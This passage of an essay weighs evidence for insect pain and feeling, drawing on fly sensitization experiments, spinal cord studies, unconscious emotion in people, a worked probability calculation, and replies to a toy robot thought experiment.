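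Crump and colleagues also discuss findings that seem to count against insect pain. Injured honeybees did not take more morphine than uninjured ones, but insects have no opioid receptors, and the feeders with and without morphine were available at the same time, so the bees might not have linked the drug to its later effects. Eisemann and colleagues reported in 1984 that insects go on using an injured foot with normal force. Crump and colleagues reply that nobody measured the force, and that wounded soldiers sometimes keep fighting too.

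These replies are fair, but if an insect in pain might well ignore its injury, then a reaction to injury is weaker evidence of pain than it would be if pain always produced one.

The eight criteria do not include lasting sensitivity after an injury or lasting agitation after a threat, so the amputated fly's allodynia adds nothing to its score. Vorjans and colleagues nevertheless expect chronic changes to be better evidence of pain-like states than brief responses, because chronic changes often require processing in the brain, whereas a brief response may be a reflex.

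### Arguments from the organization of the brain

Birch explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that Andrew Barron and Colin Klein's 2016 argument starts from a theory by the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who locates the basis of human consciousness in the midbrain, below the cortex. Merker gives an important role to the superior colliculus, which combines information from several senses and helps an animal orient itself towards objects. Barron and Klein argue that the insect's central complex, which lies between the mushroom bodies, does the same job by modelling the moving animal in its surroundings. They conclude that if this function is enough for experience in vertebrates, it should be enough in insects.

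This argument does not rely on the emotion primitives. If it is right, even a calm, uninjured fly has experiences. The argument would not show whether any of those experiences are unpleasant, but the evidence about valence would be relevant to that question.

*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021), from Brian Key's research group, rejects the first step of the argument. It describes a consensus among neuroscientists that people need the cortex for subjective experience. Merker had relied on the behaviour of rats without a cortex and of people with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cortex is missing from birth. Key's group argues that experiments in which researchers removed the superior colliculus count against Merker's theory.

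Even if people need a cortex to be conscious, other species may not. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes that theories of human consciousness often specify both a function and the tissue that performs it, and the two can give opposite answers about whether an animal is conscious. Descartes associated consciousness with the pineal gland, which many animals have, but he denied that animals are conscious because he thought they lacked language and flexible reasoning. A theory that requires cortical tissue excludes flies, while one that requires only what the cortex does leaves open whether flies are conscious. Studies of people cannot easily settle which theory is right, because in people the function and the tissue occur together.

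The biologist Shelley Adamo doubts insect pain on other grounds. In *Do insects feel pain?* (2016), she concluded that nobody knows which neural or behavioural signs would indicate the emotional part of pain in an insect, and observed that robots show more human-like pain behaviour than insects do. In 2019 she argued that insect pain is unlikely, partly because the extra neurons it would need would be a heavy burden for such a small brain. This argument is weaker than the one about robots, since nobody knows how many neurons a feeling requires.

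Klein and Barron (2016), in *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*, say that Adamo misread them, because they do not simply define experience as a kind of integrated information processing. In a longer response to commentaries on their article *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, they acknowledge that they and their critics disagree about both what subjective experience is and what the midbrain can do. New recordings from the central complex could help resolve the disagreement about the midbrain, but not the one about what subjective experience is.

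Other researchers doubt that anyone can yet answer the question. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) states that scientists do not yet know how to think about experience in species built very differently from people. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, are more optimistic about the evidence as a whole, but accept that "no formal certainty" is possible and that researchers disagree about which combination of cognition and neural function produces consciousness even in people. This uncertainty also makes it hard to exclude insects. In Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness*, a philosopher reports that the more he studied the science, the less confident he became in any theory that excludes them.

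### Defensive states and feelings

LeDoux, who proposed giving up the word "emotion", thinks that no measurement of an animal's defensive state justifies a conclusion about its feelings. Mendl, Neville and Paul (2022) report his view in *Bridging the Gap* and set out the steps needed to reach such a conclusion. Researchers first find changes in behaviour or physiology that accompany people's reports of what they feel. If they find the same changes in an animal, they infer that it is in a similar emotional state. Only then could they ask whether the animal feels it.

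The judgement-bias test assumes that negative feelings are reliably linked to pessimistic judgement in people and that evolution has preserved this link in the species being tested. Mendl and colleagues warn that such assumptions become less plausible the more distantly a species is related to people. Insects are among the most distant relatives of people on which the test has been used.

Mendl and colleagues do not share LeDoux's conclusion. They consider it unreasonable to assume that only humans have conscious emotions, and they find it especially persuasive when an animal shows the same behaviour and brain activity as people who report a specific feeling. Their example is a regret-like state in rats that had made a choice that left them worse off. This state involved the orbitofrontal cortex, which is also active when people report regret. Flies have no orbitofrontal cortex, so a similar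 result would be much harder to obtain in them.

### A spinal cord without a brain

Spinal cord experiments directly test whether lasting sensitization is a sign of feeling. In 1983 Woolf studied the withdrawal reflex, which pulls a leg away from harm, in rats whose forebrain he had disconnected. After he injured a hind foot, weaker stimuli triggered the reflex and the response was stronger. He showed that part of the change was in the spinal cord, not in the injured skin. In later experiments with Patrick Wall, he also cut the cord, so that it could not exchange signals with what remained of the brain. Even then, briefly stimulating the nociceptive fibres from a muscle made the reflex more excitable long after the stimulation ended.

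These changes are allodynia and hyperalgesia by the behavioural definitions that fly researchers use. People with a complete spinal cord injury report no sensation from their legs, but a harmful stimulus to the foot can still make the leg withdraw. Persistence and scalability therefore occur in a part of the nervous system that, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing by itself.

The spinal cord can also learn when cut off from the brain. In the 1990s James Grau and colleagues gave rats with a severed spinal cord a shock to one leg whenever the leg hung down, and the rats learned to hold it up. Yoked rats, which received the same shocks whatever position the leg was in, did not learn this, and they later failed to learn even when they could control the shocks. Yang and colleagues and Batsching and colleagues used the same yoked design to study learned helplessness in flies. Flies may therefore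 not need any feeling of helplessness, or even much of a brain, to stop responding after uncontrollable shocks.

Even apparently purposeful self-protection can occur without a brain. A frog whose brain has been destroyed will reach for the spot where a drop of acid touches its skin and wipe the acid off. Eduard Pflüger reported in 1853 that such a frog used its other foot if it could not use the usual one.

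A severed spinal cord would partly meet four of the eight pain criteria. It receives signals from nociceptors, morphine weakens its reflexes, the frog's wiping resembles flexible self-protection, and the rat learned to avoid a shock. It would fail the criteria that concern integrative brain regions and the pathways leading to them, and it has not shown motivational trade-offs. Barrett notes that many philosophers and scientists give these three criteria more weight. The spinal experiments are a good reason to agree with them and to pay less attention to the total score.

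Pflüger concluded the opposite, that the frog's spinal cord must be conscious. No experiment rules this out, because a paralysed person's report of feeling nothing comes from the brain, and the cord has no way to report anything. But anyone who follows Pflüger has to accept that a person with a severed cord may have a second set of feelings that the person knows nothing about.

The amputated fly resembles Woolf's rats in that it loses GABA in the nerve cord and not in the brain. Unlike the rats, it needs its head to respond when its leg is stimulated. Vorjans and colleagues call this crucial because it shows that the escape is not a local reflex. But this does not show that the brain feels anything while it relays the signal. Human pupils narrow in bright light through a pathway in the midbrain, and people don't feel it happen.

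In larvae, the brain may take part in sensitization. Vorjans and colleagues describe a form of the TrpA1 channel that is active mainly in brain neurons. When experimenters disrupted it, larvae no longer developed allodynia after ultraviolet damage but still responded normally to harmful heat. This is better evidence of central processing than the loss of GABA in the adult's nerve cord, although a change in the brain can also go unfelt.

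The location of the change, in the nerve cord, is not evidence against feeling either. In people, sensitization of the spinal cord increases pain because the brain receives a stronger signal. If an intact fly feels pain at 42 °C, an amputated fly may well feel it at 38 °C, and may continue to for weeks. But losing inhibitory neurons in the nerve cord is unlikely to make a fly feel pain if it felt nothing at 42 °C when intact. The amputation experiments therefore matter a great deal for estimating how often and how long a fly might be in pain, but hardly at all for deciding whether it can feel pain.

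### Emotional reactions that people do not feel

The agitation that follows a shadow may be a different case, because nobody has located the neurons that maintain it. The relevant comparison is with emotional reactions in people with intact brains. Anderson and Adolphs cite work by Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge as evidence that people can have emotions without being aware of them. In one experiment behind this claim, volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Thirsty volunteers then poured and drank more of a drink after the happy faces than after the angry ones, but their ratings of their own mood did not change.

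This reaction had valence, since the two kinds of face had opposite effects, and it carried over from faces to a drink. Researchers look for a similar reaction when they test whether shaking a fly changes its choice of odours.

Marco Tamietto and colleagues reported a related result in 2009 in patients who were blind in part of their visual field because of damage to the visual cortex. When emotional faces and bodies appeared in the blind area, the patients' facial muscles moved to match the emotion, although the patients said they had seen nothing. This is weaker evidence of an unfelt emotion, because a person can feel uneasy without having seen the cause.

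All of these studies depend on the volunteers' reports, and a questionnaire may miss a faint or brief feeling. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* cautions that conscious and unconscious processing can be hard to separate even when healthy adults look at simple stimuli. The effects were also small and short-lived compared with a fly's hesitation to return to food after ten shadows. The human results show that valence and carry-over can occur without a reported feeling, but they do not show that a strong state lasting minutes can occur without one.

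### How much a shared property can show

A calculation with illustrative figures shows why it matters how common a property is in systems that feel nothing. Suppose that, before considering a given property, we put the probability that flies feel anything at 20%. For comparison, a reader of Barrett and colleagues' summary recalls that Luke Muehlhauser, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave fruit flies 10% and 25% probabilities of being conscious.

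Suppose also that 95% of feeling systems and 70% of unfeeling ones have the property. Of 1,000 systems like the fly, 200 would feel, and 190 of those would have the property. Of the 800 that felt nothing, 560 would have it too. The probability that a system with the property feels something is therefore

190 / (190 + 560) ≈ 25%.

If only 10% of the unfeeling systems had the property, there would be 80 of them, and the probability would be 190 / (190 + 80), or about 70%. The result also depends on the starting probability:

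| Probability before the evidence | If 70% of unfeeling systems have the property | If 10% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 9% |
| 20% | 25% | 70% |
| 60% | 67% | 93% |

Someone convinced that feeling requires a cortex starts near the top of this table, and someone who accepts Barron and Klein's argument starts near the bottom. They could agree completely about the fly experiments and still disagree about whether flies feel anything.

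Finding that a fly lacks the property would be more informative than finding that it has the property. With the same figures, 5% of systems that feel and 30% of those that don't would lack it, so the probability that the fly feels would fall from 20% to 4%. An experiment that a fly could easily have failed is therefore useful even if passing it is only weak evidence of feeling.

The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether the properties are independent. Four independent properties, each present in 95% of feeling and 70% of unfeeling systems, would raise the probability of feeling from 20% to about 46%. But a single leaky integrator produces both persistence and scalability, and in the toy robot one stored number produces all four properties. If the properties nearly always occur together, finding all of them raises the probability little more than finding one, to about 25%.

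The robot shows only that the figure for unfeeling systems is above zero, since somebody could build one, not that it should be as high as 70%. The severed spinal cord is better evidence that the figure is high, because nobody designed the cord to have these properties. Natural selection also gives a reason to expect these properties in animals that feel nothing. A predator that has just passed overhead may come back, so an animal that stays alert for a while should survive more often than one that calms down at once, whether or not it feels anything.

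### Replies to the toy robot

Anyone who counts the four properties as evidence that flies feel something has to decide whether the robot, which also has them, feels something too. One option is to accept that it does, if only faintly. This is consistent, and it avoids having to say where in nature feeling begins. However, a bucket with a small hole also fills with each splash and empties slowly, so the robot's number cannot be enough for feeling on its own. The robot's valence isn't enough either, because it depends on a rule that the designer could reverse in one line of code, so that a high value of *x* made the robot seek out hot surfaces. It would be odd if this edit turned an unpleasant feeling into a pleasant one. Requiring both the number and the rules excludes the bucket, but then feeling depends on how the system is organized, and we would still have to say how much organization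 it needs.

A second reply is that feeling needs a much richer functional organization than the robot has. Klein and Barron (2025) propose one in *Phenomenal interface theory*. An animal that moves around, senses things at a distance and pursues goals has to choose between different kinds of options, such as a meal and a safe place. To compare them, its brain converts information from its senses, body and memory into a common format and estimates the value of each option. Klein and Barron argue that this process results in consciousness, separates the animal from its surroundings and gives it a point of view.

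Unlike the robot, a hungry male fly may weigh harm against reward when it crosses a shock zone to reach food. The neurons that affect its decision are in the fan-shaped body, part of the central complex. Such choices suggest a common scale of value, which pleasure and pain may provide in people. On this view, Bodas and colleagues' experiment on these flies is more relevant to feeling than anything that happens to an amputated fly on a hot plate. Crump and colleagues make a similar point about bumblebees that enter hot feeders for sweeter sugar water.

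An engineer could also build a robot with a map, a memory and competing goals. Klein and Barron use a term from reinforcement learning for the values that an animal computes, and artificial agents already compute such values. If the robot still seems to feel nothing, the same problem remains with a more complicated robot. If it does seem to feel something, that judgment rests on a theory of consciousness that researchers do not agree on. Critics of the 2016 argument asked why a bee could not perform all the right functions without any awareness, and a more detailed list of functions does not answer that question.

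Others would require a living body that regulates itself. Anderson and Adolphs mention Antonio Damasio and Bud Craig's view that human feelings largely reflect the brain's awareness of the body's internal condition, such as a racing heart or an empty gut. Unlike the robot, a fly must keep its water, energy and temperature within limits to stay alive, and hunger changes how it responds to harm.

This reply is hard to state in a way that excludes the robot for a good reason. If regulation is what matters, a robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low is regulating itself. If metabolism matters, someone has to explain why, since yeast and plants have metabolism too. A severed spinal cord is also part of a living body, and the volunteers who drank more without a change in their mood were alive too. Being alive may be necessary for feeling, but the four properties are not evidence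 of feeling just because the animal that has them is alive.

The remaining reply is that the properties are evidence only in animals related to us. People know from their own case that a state with these properties can be felt, and related animals may have inherited the same kind of state. Birch has made a related argument about artificial intelligence. A language model learns from human writing, so it can reproduce the signs of feeling without whatever causes them in animals. Flies don't learn their responses to injury from human descriptions of pain. The toy robot is a simpler example, because its designer deliberately gave it the properties.

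This reply explains better than the others why the same observation could count as evidence for a fly and not for a robot, but its support is weak for flies. The last common ancestor of flies and people lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Anderson and Adolphs think it likely that the emotion primitives evolved independently to serve several purposes. If so, persistence in flies and in people may have evolved separately, as wings did in flies and birds. Close relationship is not enough either, since a rat's spinal cord and brain belong to the same animal.

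The reply also implies that these properties are evidence of feeling only in our evolutionary relatives. Anderson and Adolphs ask how visitors to Mars could tell whether the little green men who approached their spaceship had emotions. If the reply is right, nothing a Martian did could count as evidence. A more moderate version would let common descent strengthen the evidence without making it a requirement. How much it strengthens the evidence for flies depends on whether the common ancestor of flies and humans already had emotion-like states. Biologists could investigate this by looking for the same states, and the same molecules behind them, in many more groups of animals.
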